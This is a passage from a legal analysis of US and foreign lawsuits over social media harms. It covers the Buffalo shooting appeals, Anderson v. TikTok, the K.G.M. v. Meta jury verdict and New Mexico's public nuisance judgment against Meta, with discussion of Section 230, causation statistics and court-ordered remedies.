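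The trial judge let the suits proceed in March 2024, but the Appellate Division, New York's intermediate appeals court, dismissed them by three votes to two in July 2025. The majority held that the plaintiffs could not plausibly claim that Gendron would have murdered anyone had he been addicted to "cooking tutorials or cat videos". The claim therefore depended on what other people had posted, so Section 230 barred it. If the plaintiffs relied on addiction alone, they could not show that it had caused the killings.

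Addiction could still have been a cause of the killings even if, as the argument about cat videos shows, it would not have been enough by itself. Gendron may have needed both the racist posts and the compulsive scrolling to become a killer, in which case the killings would not have happened if either had been missing. The two dissenting judges accepted the suits as design claims, which are based on how a product is built rather than the content it carries, and thought a jury should decide causation.

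New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, upheld the dismissal by four votes to three on 23 November 2026. It relied on causation instead of Section 230 for the claims against Meta, Google and Reddit. Reuters' *Social media companies not liable for Buffalo mass shooting* (2026) quotes the majority as writing that Gendron's actions were "so extraordinary as to sever the causal chain". The court dismissed the claims against Discord, Twitch, Amazon and 4chan under Section 230, because the plaintiffs had not identified the features that made those services addictive.

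The ruling will help the companies less than the result suggests. Law professor Eric Goldman notes that the majority opinion is unsigned and six paragraphs long (Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*). A footnote limits it to cases where addictive features harmed the attacker and not the plaintiffs directly. Judge Caitlin Halligan, who supplied the fourth vote, agreed with the dissenters that the plaintiffs had adequately alleged wrongful design. She had "little doubt" that a plaintiff could sufficiently link a platform's design to mental health harm in young users.

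### When a killer's choice breaks the chain

The companies won in both cases partly on proximate cause, the rule that defendants are liable only for consequences they could reasonably have foreseen. A plaintiff can pass the but-for test and still fail on proximate cause. Suppose 300 million people use a feed and 30 of them commit massacres, when only ten would have done so without it. The relative risk is 3, so there is a 67% probability that the feed caused any given massacre, which satisfies the but-for test. But only one user in ten million committed a massacre, and the company could not have known which user would.

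A company that knew these figures could still have foreseen about 20 extra massacres. The New York judges disagreed over which kind of foresight matters. Halligan feared that if a correlation between social media use and a harmful act were enough, liability would "sweep broadly, to say the least". In her dissent, Judge Jenny Rivera thought juries should decide whether mass shootings had become common enough to put the companies on notice. Her approach suits diffuse harm better, because a company can predict only the total amount of such harm. But nobody has figures like these for a real feed, so a jury would have had to guess.

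### Anderson v. TikTok and the question left open in Moody

One federal appeals court has treated recommendations differently. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a child who accidentally killed herself attempting a "Blackout Challenge" shown in a video TikTok had recommended to her. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, reasoned from *Moody* that if arranging posts is a platform's own expression, the recommendation was TikTok's own speech. Section 230 protects only against claims over other people's speech, so it did not apply. According to Goldman's *Section 230 Still Works in the Fourth Circuit (For Now)*, TikTok later abandoned its appeal to the Supreme Court.

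The Appellate Division rejected this reasoning in the Buffalo case. The court argued that if ranking a post made it the platform's own speech, platforms would be liable for every defamatory post they ranked, as Prodigy had been. It added that the First Amendment would protect such speech anyway, a defence TikTok had not raised.

That defence may not cover every feed. In a footnote to *Moody*, the Supreme Court said it was not addressing feeds that respond "solely to how users act online", with no regard to content standards. An editor who prefers some views to others expresses something, but it is less clear what a company expresses by showing people whatever they will probably click on. The Appellate Division thought the footnote did not apply in the Buffalo case, because the plaintiffs had alleged that the companies chose material to maximise Gendron's engagement. That distinction is weak,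 since a company would build the kind of feed the footnote describes by predicting engagement from behaviour. A better reason not to apply the footnote is that most large platforms also remove or demote posts that break their rules.

In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled in *Meta v. Bonta*, a challenge to a state law on addictive feeds. He held that algorithms driven by users' history promote the users' speech and not the platforms', according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*. This makes it easier for states to regulate feeds, but it could hurt people who sue for damages. If a feed contains only users' speech, the platform has a weaker First Amendment defence but a stronger claim to Section 230 immunity, and the reasoning in *Anderson* no longer holds.

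### Myanmar and Ethiopia

Two Rohingya women sued Meta on behalf of a proposed class of people harmed by anti-Rohingya violence in Myanmar. They alleged that Meta had arranged for phones there to come with Facebook installed and had tuned its algorithms to boost "toxic posts" for engagement and advertising revenue (Forster, Parker and colleagues, lawyers at Crowell & Moring, 2026). In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case under Section 230 (*Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms*, 2026).

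All three judges joined separate opinions saying that their court's precedents had stretched the statute too far. Judge Marsha Berzon, joined by Judge William Fletcher, would protect decisions to publish, withdraw or alter posts, but not decisions to promote them or to connect users. Judge Ryan Nelson would still protect the "primitive" algorithms in this case, but not modern personalised ones. The algorithms in this case did not learn from individual users' habits. The women asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta was opposing the request in June 2026 (Curley, 2026, *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*).

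Section 230 does not bind courts in other countries. In December 2022 two Ethiopians and a Kenyan rights group, the Katiba Institute, sued Meta in Nairobi, where contractors moderated Facebook posts from the region. One plaintiff, Abrham Meareg, is the son of a chemistry professor whom gunmen killed in 2021, during the war in Tigray, after people had identified and threatened him in Facebook posts. The plaintiffs want Meta to change its algorithm and pay into a fund for victims of violence incited on Facebook. In April 2025 Kenya's High Court ruled that it had jurisdiction, which Meta had disputed. The court did not decide whether Meta was at fault or had caused the killing.

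### Would hosting shrink?

Supporters of broad immunity argue that platforms have too many posts to show without ranking them, and that even a chronological feed is a ranking. If companies lost immunity by ranking posts, they could be sued over almost any post, and because they could not check them all, they would remove whatever looked risky. The Appellate Division feared that the internet would shrink to "mere message boards", and that marginalised groups would lose the most. TechFreedom's *Section 230 Protects Platforms from Liability for Recommendation Algorithms*, a statement on its brief in the Buffalo case, adds that autoplay and endless scrolling are also editorial choices. It argues that a website should not lose protection for being "too effective" at publishing.

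This is a strong objection to *Anderson*, whose reasoning covers any post that an algorithm selects, but a weaker one to narrower rules. Under Rushing's rule, Facebook could host and rank the same posts as it does now, and would be liable only for messages it writes itself, such as an invitation to join a group. Berzon's rule would be harder to apply, because every feed has to put something at the top.

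A platform that loses immunity can still win the case, because the plaintiff must prove carelessness and causation. Meta won in New York's highest court without Section 230. But Meta can afford years of litigation, while a small forum may delete a post to avoid a lawsuit, even one it would win.

The opposing argument is that ranking is the company's own conduct, because Facebook chose the weights that put some users' posts at the top. This is a good reason to hold a company responsible for its weights, but it doesn't show that other weights would have prevented a murder. None of the experiments on feeds measured violence.

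## K.G.M. v. Meta: one user's claim before a jury

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a 20-year-old woman who had used their apps since she was a small child. Hers was the first US lawsuit over social media addiction to reach a verdict (Bansal, 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). She appears in court papers as K.G.M., and her lawyers called her Kaley. Unlike the families who sued over extremist violence, she was the user, so no killer's decision came between the feed and the injury. But depression and anxiety are common, and she had other reasons to suffer from them.

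### Kaley's claim

Kaley started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and told the jury that as a child she was on social media "all day long", according to Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). CBS News reported that she described an emotional "rush" from likes and notifications. In 2023, aged 17, she sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) lists her injuries as emotional distress, anxiety, depression, self-harm and body dysmorphia (a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance).

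Her lawyers turned a complaint about products with billions of users into a personal injury claim by linking particular features to harms she said she had suffered. Infinite scroll loads more posts as the user nears the end of the page, and she testified that TikTok's version had made her lose sleep. Autoplay starts the next video automatically, and she said that on YouTube it had contributed to her addiction. The lawyers also blamed notifications and recommendation algorithms. Carolina Rossini, a law professor, wrote in the Cobb County Courier that such features work on the same principles as slot machines, which reward players at unpredictable moments.

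K.G.M. claimed that the companies had designed and run their platforms carelessly, and that they had failed to warn users of the danger. The jury did not have to decide whether an app is a "product", because it was asked about the "design or operation" of a platform.

Kaley's lawsuit was one of a group that California's courts had assigned to one judge, Carolyn Kuhl. The group had grown to more than 3,000 cases by November 2026. Kaley's case went to trial first, as a bellwether, or test trial.

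### How Judge Kuhl separated design from content

Section 230 would have barred Kaley's case if she had blamed the posts she saw. In October 2023 Kuhl allowed the negligence claims to go ahead because they concerned "the design features of the platforms", Carrier Management reported. Kuhl pointed to the "obvious inequality" between "unsophisticated minors" and companies with total control over how their platforms worked.

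All four companies later asked for summary judgment, which a judge grants when no important fact is in dispute. Kuhl refused on 5 November 2025. Meta had argued that infinite scroll merely led Kaley to content. Kuhl ruled that a company can still be liable for a feature that "impelled a user to continue to consume content that proved harmful" (Los Angeles Superior Court, 2025). California courts do not grant immunity just because the injury would not have happened without somebody else's post.

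Meta also argued that the First Amendment protects its choices about how to present posts. Kuhl replied that endless scrolling differs from an editor's selection because it affects how people use a platform regardless of what the posts are about.

This reasoning narrowed the plaintiff's case. According to Calvert, Kuhl instructed the jury that a company could not be liable for "recommending any third-party content". Jurors also had to disregard what was in the posts and videos. They could therefore blame Instagram for its endless feed but not for choosing what appeared in it. Engagement ranking, the part of a feed that researchers have studied most closely, was largely outside the case.

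A federal judge in California has interpreted Section 230 differently. In 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held, in a ruling on related claims, that the law "insulates the design and deployment of most features", though it let claims over missing warnings continue. In June 2026 a federal ruling on the states' claims against Meta treated infinite scroll as a protected feature, according to Quartz (2026), whereas another California court left that feature to a jury.

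### The evidence on causation

The companies had tried to exclude the plaintiffs' experts on general causation, meaning whether the apps can cause such illnesses at all. At a hearing, Kuhl asked whether users could testify without experts that social media had caused their distress. Bloomberg's *Social Media Judge Eyes Users' Authority to Testify on Distress* reports that she raised the example of litigation over Lipitor, a cholesterol drug. A federal court had excluded the experts in that case, refused to let patients testify that the drug had caused their diabetes, and ruled for the manufacturer, Pfizer.

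Kaley avoided that outcome because in September 2025 Kuhl allowed 10 of the 11 experts to testify (Bronstad, 2025, *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases*). One of them, Dr Kara Bagot, concluded that platform features could cause the kinds of harm Kaley described. For example, she thought Snapchat's streaks (which reward friends for messaging every day), disappearing messages and beauty filters raised the risk of anxiety, eating disorders and compulsive use.

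On specific causation, whether the apps had harmed Kaley herself, Kuhl's November ruling relied heavily on Kaley's testimony that social media had "contributed to" her anxiety and depression. This is weak evidence, since nobody can observe how her life would have gone without social media. But Kuhl only had to decide whether there was a dispute for a jury to settle. In Snap's case, Kuhl thought it enough that Kaley had used Snapchat and that an expert had said its features can cause such harms. Many other unhappy teenagers could get to trial under that standard.

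ByteDance, TikTok's owner at the time, argued that Kaley was ill before she joined TikTok. Kuhl left the jury to decide whether the app had "contributed to or increased" her existing problems.

The warning claim had more direct evidence of what would have happened otherwise. Kaley's mother learned of the dangers only from the television programme *60 Minutes*, long after her daughter had started using the apps. She testified that if she had known earlier, she "would have never given K.G.M. a phone".

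### The trial and the verdict

TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, which began in late January 2026. Over about a month, jurors heard evidence and argument, including testimony from Kaley, Mark Zuckerberg and Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. Her lead lawyer, Mark Lanier, argued that both remaining defendants knew they were harming children and put profit first. Mike Masnick, who opposes the verdict, writes in Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* that internal documents in which employees raised safety concerns were some of the most damaging evidence. Before the trial, Bloomberg's *New Social Media Company Documents Revealed as Case Nears Trial* had described Meta documents linking beauty filters to greater body dissatisfaction.

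Meta blamed Kaley's turbulent home life. She had been around domestic abuse as a young child, and Meta stressed that "not one of her therapists identified social media as the cause", PBS reported. That point is weaker than it sounds, because a therapist can treat a patient without working out what made her ill. Goldman (2026), in *Comments on the Jury Verdict*, also notes some evidence that social media had helped her cope. YouTube focused less on her medical history. It argued that it was a video platform, not social media, according to WCCB Charlotte's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*.

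Meta argued, in a statement quoted by The Jesse Kelly Show (2026), that jurors had only to consider whether Kaley's troubles "would have existed without Instagram". But jurors had to answer a different question on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026): "Was Meta's negligence a substantial factor in causing harm to K.G.M.?" They answered yes for both companies, and also found that both had failed to give adequate warnings. Good Morning America reported that the vote was ten to two on every question. California requires nine of twelve jurors to agree in a civil case.

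The jury awarded $3 million in compensation. It also found, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that both companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud, and added $3 million in punitive damages. Meta's share of the total was 70%, or $4.2 million, and YouTube's was $1.8 million.

The 70% assigned to Meta compares it only with YouTube, and does not mean that Instagram caused 70% of Kaley's illness. The damages page of the *Verdict Form* had lines for just these two defendants, and their figures had to add up to 100%. It had no line for Kaley's family, TikTok or Snap.

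### How a jury could find causation

On population statistics alone, Kaley would probably have lost. The college study's relative risk of 1.08 gives a probability of causation of only 7%.

Personal evidence can raise the probability that the product caused the illness above 50% if that evidence is more likely when the product was the cause than when something else was. Before this evidence is considered, the odds that the product was the cause are the relative risk minus 1. Multiplying them by how many times more likely the evidence is when the product was the cause gives the new odds, and the plaintiff wins if these exceed 1, which is equivalent to 50%.

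| Relative risk | Probability of causation from statistics alone | How many times better the personal evidence must fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.08 | 7% | more than 12.5 |
| 1.2 | 17% | more than 5 |
| 1.5 | 33% | more than 2 |
| 2.0 | 50% | more than 1 |

Suppose a plaintiff says she lay awake scrolling. Perhaps 80% of teenagers whose depression came from social media would report such nights, and so would 40% of other depressed teenagers, since depressed people often sleep badly and reach for their phones. Her account is then twice as likely if social media caused her depression. With a relative risk of 1.2, it raises the odds that social media was the cause from 0.2 to 0.4, or a probability of 29%. A second, independent piece of evidence that is three times as likely if social media was the cause would raise the odds to 1.2, or 55%, and she would win.

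Kaley may also have had better odds than the average user. The college estimate covers young adults with access to an early version of Facebook, while she was a child who, by her own account, spent all day on several apps. Nobody has measured the relative risk for children like her.

Kaley's list of injuries also helped her case because Kuhl counted social media addiction among them, and nobody can become addicted to social media without using it. Like cholera, this injury is defined by its cause, so there is no background rate to subtract. The companies could still argue that it is not a real illness, or that without Instagram she would have been just as addicted to something else.

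Finally, the jury did not have to find that the apps were the main cause. According to a lawyer's analysis for Thomson Reuters (2026), the test in negligence is whether the defendant was a substantial factor in the harm, and there can be more than one such factor. California's model instruction defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and that is more than remote or trivial. If abuse had made Kaley anxious and Instagram made her anxiety worse, both could be substantial factors. The relative risk in the college study mainly reflects whether people became depressed, so it would miss much of this worsening.

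Techdirt's Masnick thinks the standard is so loose that almost any unhappy user could meet it. He argues that the jury could not have rigorously separated the effects of social media from Kaley's other troubles, and that it based its decision on "vibes and sympathy". He goes too far when he says researchers have failed every time they looked for a causal link, because the college study and the deactivation experiments found small effects. But juries do not give reasons, so nobody can tell whether the ten jurors weighed the evidence carefully or just disliked Meta.

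### Can design be separated from content?

Goldman calls the line between design and content "illusory". He argues that social media consists of other people's posts, so choosing how to present them is an editorial decision of the kind Section 230 protects. Masnick makes the same objection by imagining an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications, but where every post is a video of paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it or sue.

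This shows that the features need content to do harm. Testing whether the features matter too requires keeping the posts the same and changing the design. Suppose a girl sees her usual Instagram posts but must press a button after every 20, and she falls asleep an hour earlier. Since the posts are the same, the endless scroll must have been keeping her awake for that hour. Kuhl's ruling of November 2025 requires only that the design have this kind of effect.

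In a June 2026 ruling, she made a stronger claim, that there was substantial evidence Meta's features had harmed Kaley "regardless of the content that was ultimately viewed or shared" (quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). The paint-drying example refutes this claim if it is taken literally. The claim is more defensible if it means that many kinds of content would have had the same effect.

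That seems right for some injuries and wrong for others. Any video that holds a child's attention late at night can keep the child from sleeping, including cat videos, the example that led the court to reject the addiction argument in the Buffalo case. Body dysmorphia is harder to separate from content, because it surely matters whether a girl is looking at models or recipes. It is easier to hold the company liable for a beauty filter, since the company made it. The jury awarded one sum for all the injuries, so an appeals court that accepted the theory for only some of them could not tell how much of the award to uphold.

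Calvert also quotes the legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky's objection that all media try to keep their audience, as novels and television series do with cliffhangers. The plaintiffs reply that these companies built features to prolong children's use and knew the likely harm. *What Teen Accounts Show About Platform Design and Liability* adds that Meta's special accounts for teenagers show that companies can make their platforms safer. That helps to show that a different design was possible, but not that it would have protected Kaley's health.

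Masnick also worries about what companies will learn from the trial. If employees' warnings become evidence for plaintiffs, a cautious lawyer will advise staff to stop looking for problems or writing them down. This would be a serious loss because some of the most useful research on diffuse harm has come from inside Meta. But ignorance isn't a complete defence, since a company can also be negligent if it ignores a danger it should have known about.

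### Appeals and settlements

Kuhl refused on 9 June 2026 to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026), and YouTube followed later that month. Goldman expects the appeals to raise Section 230, the First Amendment, the cause of Kaley's illness, and whether product liability law applies to an intangible service. If the companies win on either of the first two, that could end many of the other California cases.

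No second jury has reached a verdict in the California group. TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled with the plaintiff whose trial was due in July, and she then dropped her case against Meta. The next trial was to combine the claims of two teenagers, Kadence, 18, from Mississippi, and Shawna, 16, from Illinois. TikTok and YouTube settled some weeks beforehand. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta settled during jury selection on 30 October, leaving Snap as the only defendant. Snap settled with both plaintiffs on 2 November on confidential terms.

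The law professor Gregory Dickinson told Bansal that the companies have decent defences, especially on causation, but are settling even cases they might win because they fear a massive verdict. They also had little reason to expect Kuhl to end the cases before trial. In August she again refused Meta judgment in one of the coordinated cases, citing expert evidence that its platforms "in fact do cause the harms alleged", according to MLex's *Meta denied judgment against claims in California social media addiction case* (2026).

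### What thousands of claims can do

Bellwether trials are meant to show how often plaintiffs win and how much a claim is worth. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won $6 million, as Kaley did, the total would be $18 billion. If only a third of them won, it would be $6 billion. One verdict is too little evidence to distinguish between these possibilities, and each settlement removes a trial that would have provided more.

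Even so, the threat of such sums may protect people who never sue. If Meta ended infinite scroll for all minors to avoid more trials, a boy who loses ten minutes' sleep a night would benefit as well as a girl with a diagnosis. The lawsuits have also made internal documents public. But the jury awarded Kaley money and did not order either company to change its design. Bloomberg's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026) notes that the sum will barely affect their balance sheets. Settlements set no precedent, and a company may treat them as a running cost.

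The claims also do not add up to the total harm. Each plaintiff needs an injury serious enough to justify years of litigation, and must let the defence search her life for other causes. Daily Journal's *Alternative cause evidence allowed in social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Kuhl allowed evidence of such causes, including sexual assault, in a later case. Some people with good claims will decide not to sue.

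Most people who are only slightly harmed have no legal claim. The college students who used TikTok would have paid $28 on average for everyone to leave it for four weeks. Across 100 million users, a loss of that size would come to $2.8 billion, but no lawyer would take a $28 claim, and the law does not usually treat a slightly worse month as an injury. Damages depend on who can sue, so a company could reduce what it pays by protecting its heaviest users without reducing everyone else's small losses.

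## New Mexico v. Meta: treating the harm as a public nuisance

On 6 August 2026 a judge in Santa Fe ruled that Facebook and Instagram had created a public nuisance in New Mexico, and ordered their owner, Meta, to pay $567 million towards reducing it. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety. The state was the plaintiff, so unlike Kaley in Los Angeles, it did not have to prove that Instagram had made a particular child ill. No court had previously found that a social media platform had created a public nuisance, according to Lubin's *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* (2026), an article by one of the state's expert witnesses.

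In October 2026, a judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate lawsuit that New Mexico brought over privacy on Facebook (Scripps News, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*, 2026).

### What counts as a public nuisance

New Mexico's older nuisance cases involved problems such as a horse corral that plagued a neighbourhood with flies and a sewage plant that contaminated the groundwater. The judgment against Meta, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), also relies on a 1940 ruling about a man who practised medicine without the necessary skill. He was a nuisance because he endangered the health of a whole community, even though the case had nothing to do with land.

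The state had to show that Meta was a cause of an unreasonable interference with a public right. New Mexico also has a nuisance statute, which applies only to those who act knowingly and without lawful authority. Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid found against Meta under both the statute and the older judge-made law, neither of which requires an intent to harm. As evidence that Meta acted knowingly, he cited testimony about a 2018 internal report that described autoplay and endless scroll as "addictive-like".

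A public nuisance must harm a right that the public shares, not just a large number of people. Waste that spoils a stream for 50 landowners gives them 50 private complaints, but it is a public nuisance if it kills the fish in a river where anyone may fish. Meta argued that its platforms are private services. Biedscheid replied that the effects reach public schools, hospitals and the police. A child psychiatrist had testified that children slept in emergency room corridors while they waited for a psychiatric bed. A police commander said officers needed a warrant to read about 75% of Meta's reports of suspected child exploitation, because nobody at Meta had looked at them first.

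Nuisance law suits diffuse harm better than a claim for damages does, because the state can add up injuries that are too small or uncertain for any individual to sue over. It can also include harm to people who don't use the platforms. A girl who never uses Instagram has no claim when her classmates' phones disrupt a lesson, but the disruption counts towards the nuisance.

### The jury's 75,000 violations

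The case had two phases. From 2 February to 24 March 2026, a jury considered whether Meta had misled the public about the safety of its platforms, in breach of the state's Unfair Practices Act. In May, Biedscheid heard the nuisance claim without a jury.

The judge told the jurors to measure the deception by counting the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. The jurors arrived at 75,000 and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. About 195,000 people aged 13 to 17 in the state were using Instagram each month in March 2024, so the count is equivalent to 38% of them. Jurors do not explain their figures, and this jury deliberated for less than a day, according to Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million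 Fund*.

A civil penalty punishes a breach of the law and does not compensate anyone, so the state did not need to show that any of the 75,000 had fallen ill. The nuisance claim required unreasonable conduct by Meta, and Biedscheid later treated the verdict as evidence of it.

### The factory and its pollution

Meta's own lawyers compared the company to a polluting factory to limit what the judge could order. They argued that a court can make a factory stop its emissions and clean up the damage, but should not close it, obstruct production, or charge the owner for illnesses the smoke did not cause. Biedscheid accepted all of this and then applied the comparison to liability. In his version, the platforms are the factory, the posts and advertisements are its products, and the pollution is psychological harm to children and their sexual exploitation.

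The comparison works well for exploitation, which was partly a by-product of tuning for engagement. Meta's software recommended whichever accounts a user seemed likely to engage with. In an internal test in June 2019, 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to groomers belonged to teenagers. An employee wrote in 2020 that the "People You May Know" feature was responsible for 80% of the rule-breaking connections between adults and minors. Arturo Béjar, the former engineering director, testified that the product "is very good at connecting people with interests", including people whose interest was little girls. Meta can stop recommending children to strangers without changing much else about the service.

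Psychological harm is harder to remove than pollution. A steel mill can filter soot from its smoke without changing its steel, but a teenager who cannot stop scrolling at midnight is being harmed by the product itself. This problem arose again when the judge had to decide which features he could change.

### Causation across a population

The most important numbers came from Zachary Ward, an expert in health science, who estimated that 21% of New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern would not have had it but for social media. Out of every 1,000 children that age, roughly 480 had a concern, and about 100 of those had it because of social media.

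Any one of the 480 children would lose a lawsuit on this evidence alone, since 21% is well below 50%. But the state could rely on the 100 extra cases without knowing which children they were.

Ward's estimate is probably too high, or at least much less certain than the judgment suggests. He used a 2023 survey of students, adjusted for the other influences that the survey recorded, and drew on the medical literature. This is still correlational evidence, which can overstate an effect. His figure for symptoms of depression was 26%, over three times the 7% implied by the study of Facebook's arrival at colleges. Today's teenagers use these apps far more than students did in 2005, which may explain some of the gap.

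Three of Meta's experts testified that scientific studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health harms. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh the evidence as a whole, including what doctors and teachers had seen. He also thought the percentages were not essential, reasoning that features that display popularity and encourage use at all hours would very probably increase anxiety, depression and lost sleep. This is close to common sense for sleep, but for depression he assumed much of what the experts were arguing about.

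Meta also pointed out that the crisis has other causes, and the judge agreed that it does. New Mexico's children face poverty, abuse and community violence, and Meta's competitors run similar apps. He gave several answers:

- As in California, a cause need not be the only one. New Mexico's standard jury instruction requires a "significant link" to the harm.
- Under the "eggshell plaintiff" rule, a defendant who injures an unusually fragile person is responsible for the full injury. Meta therefore cannot complain that New Mexico's teenagers were vulnerable already.
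- Other companies' contributions do not excuse Meta's. More teenagers used YouTube and TikTok every day, but school staff had named Instagram as their largest source of trouble.

The eggshell rule is only a partial answer to Meta's point. Under the rule, a defendant must pay for the full severity of an injury it caused, but the state must still prove that Meta caused the injury. If poverty accounts for a child's depression and Instagram added nothing, the rule doesn't apply. So the state's case still depends on the statistical evidence and on how large a contribution must be to count as "substantial", for which the law sets no number. Someone who accepted 7% instead of 26% could still call it substantial, given how many children are affected, but the finding would look much less secure.

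### From $3.7 billion to $567 million

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, asked for $3.7 billion at the start of the second phase, according to *Meta Owes $3.7B For 'Public Nuisance,' NM AG Tells Judge* (Salvatore, 2026). The child welfare expert Dana Weiner drew up the state's 15-year plan. Judge Biedscheid started from its cost estimates and made three main cuts. He allowed only five years of spending, because a longer plan would treat harms that do not exist yet. He refused to make Meta pay for new hospitals or clinics, and he reduced the total because other companies share the blame.

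| Purpose of the money | Amount |
|---|---|
| Treatment | $420 million |
| Screening and assessment | $90 million |
| Awareness and prevention | $33 million |
| Referral and coordination | $15 million |
| Running and evaluating the programme | $9 million |
| Total | $567 million |

The judgment gives no percentage for any of the cuts. If the $3.7 billion had been spread evenly over 15 years, five years would have come to $1.23 billion, and the other reductions would have removed a little over half of that. This is only a rough guide, because the real spending would have been uneven.

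The reduction for other companies' shares fits poorly with the finding on causation. Biedscheid held Meta liable for the nuisance whatever its competitors had done, then reduced the amount it owed, partly based on its market share, citing fairness. The result is a kind of proportional liability, which an individual plaintiff with a 21% chance of being right cannot get.

The fund is also different from damages. New Mexico's nuisance statute provides for abatement, which requires the defendant to reduce the nuisance or pay to repair its effects. It does not provide for compensation, so the fund will not pay individual children. *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site* (Zweifel-Keegan) likens the payment to the cost of an environmental clean-up, as distinct from the jury's penalty for past misconduct. The payment and the penalty total $942 million. *Meta hit with half-billion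 fine, compared by judge to polluting factory* (Ortutay and Yu, 2026) reports that Meta's profit in 2025 was about $60 billion. At that rate, Meta earns $942 million in under six days.

### What the judge ordered and what he refused

The orders apply only to accounts in New Mexico, mostly for five years. On Facebook and Instagram, Meta must:

- limit users under 18 to 90 hours a month across the two apps
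- stop most push notifications to them from 10 pm to 7 am, and during school hours in term time
- hide "like" counts from them unless a parent agrees otherwise
- stop recommending their accounts to adults they are not connected with, and block messages from such adults
- prevent its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised conversations with them
- ask for proof of age from users it believes are under 13, and mark the account for deletion if they do not provide it within 30 days
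- show regular notices about risks and safety tools, which the state must approve.

The 90-hour monthly limit equals three hours a day. Lubin writes that the most active 1% of New Mexico's teenagers spent more than 30 hours a week on the two apps, or about 130 hours a month. They would have to cut their use by almost a third, while most teenagers would notice no difference. The limit makes sense if the harm is concentrated in the heaviest users, as Lubin argues. But the 2020 deactivation experiment, which studied adults, did not find that heavy users gained significantly more from leaving.

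Biedscheid turned down the requests that would have changed the feed itself.

| What the state wanted | Why the judge refused |
|---|---|
| Changes to recommendation algorithms | The requests were too vague to measure, would interfere unreasonably with Meta's business, and would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230 by altering how posts appear |
| An end to autoplay and infinite scroll | Competitors use the same features, so restricting Meta alone could harm it unreasonably; the change might also violate the First Amendment and Section 230 |
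| Stricter age checks | Federal law restricts the collection of data from children under 13, and obstacles on Meta's apps alone would send users elsewhere |
| A ban on encrypted messages on Facebook | Few teenagers in the state use Facebook, and encryption benefits other people |
| An independent child safety monitor | The state had not said clearly what the monitor would measure or what would count as compliance |

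News reports differ on why Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay and infinite scroll. ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) mentions only the competitors, while Hendrix quotes the passage that gives both grounds. The judgment relies on both. Biedscheid decided which features to restrict by how closely each is tied to the presentation of posts. He felt able to restrict notifications and "like" counts because a notification can arrive when the app is closed and Meta adds the "like" count to a post.

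His reasoning is hard to reconcile with his ruling on liability. He held that Section 230 did not protect Meta because the state's claim concerned the design of the platforms and not the content. He found that autoplay and infinite scroll helped make the apps "irresistibly compelling" for many users, but he declined to order changes to them, partly because of Section 230. The distinction is defensible, because ordering a company to display posts differently interferes with publishing more directly than making it pay for the consequences does. Even so, Meta can keep optimising its feed for engagement in New Mexico while it pays to treat the effects.

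Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told ABC News that the features the judge left alone have played a very important role in problematic use. News From The States reported that Torrez called the ruling historic but complained that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do.

Meta immediately said it would appeal. Torrez expected the process to take months or years and said he would press the court to make Meta pay as soon as possible, according to Good Morning America. The five-year period stops running during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Later in August, the company reached a wider settlement with almost every US state.

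### Lead paint, opioids and regulation by judges

Biedscheid relied heavily on *People v. ConAgra*, a 2017 decision in which a California appeals court held lead paint manufacturers liable for a public nuisance because they had wrongfully promoted the paint. The companies argued that each should be liable only for its own contribution, but the court replied that "proportionality is not a causation issue". It also approved a fund to pay for the clean-up in advance, a remedy no New Mexico court had ever ordered.

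The lead paint case was easier in some respects, because a blood test can show that a child has absorbed lead and a contractor can strip the paint from a wall. No test can show that Instagram caused a teenager's depression, and treating the depression would not remove its source.

Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected a nuisance claim over opioids in 2021. It overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not extend to making, marketing and selling a lawful product. One reason was that a manufacturer no longer controls its pills after selling them. That reason does not help Meta, which still runs its platforms and can change them quickly. Another was that a company could remain liable indefinitely. That is a reasonable concern about social media too, although Biedscheid's five-year limit partly addresses it. Courts elsewhere have been more willing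 to apply nuisance law. In 2025 the Fourth Circuit held, in a case against opioid distributors, that West Virginia law allows a court to order payments towards abatement.

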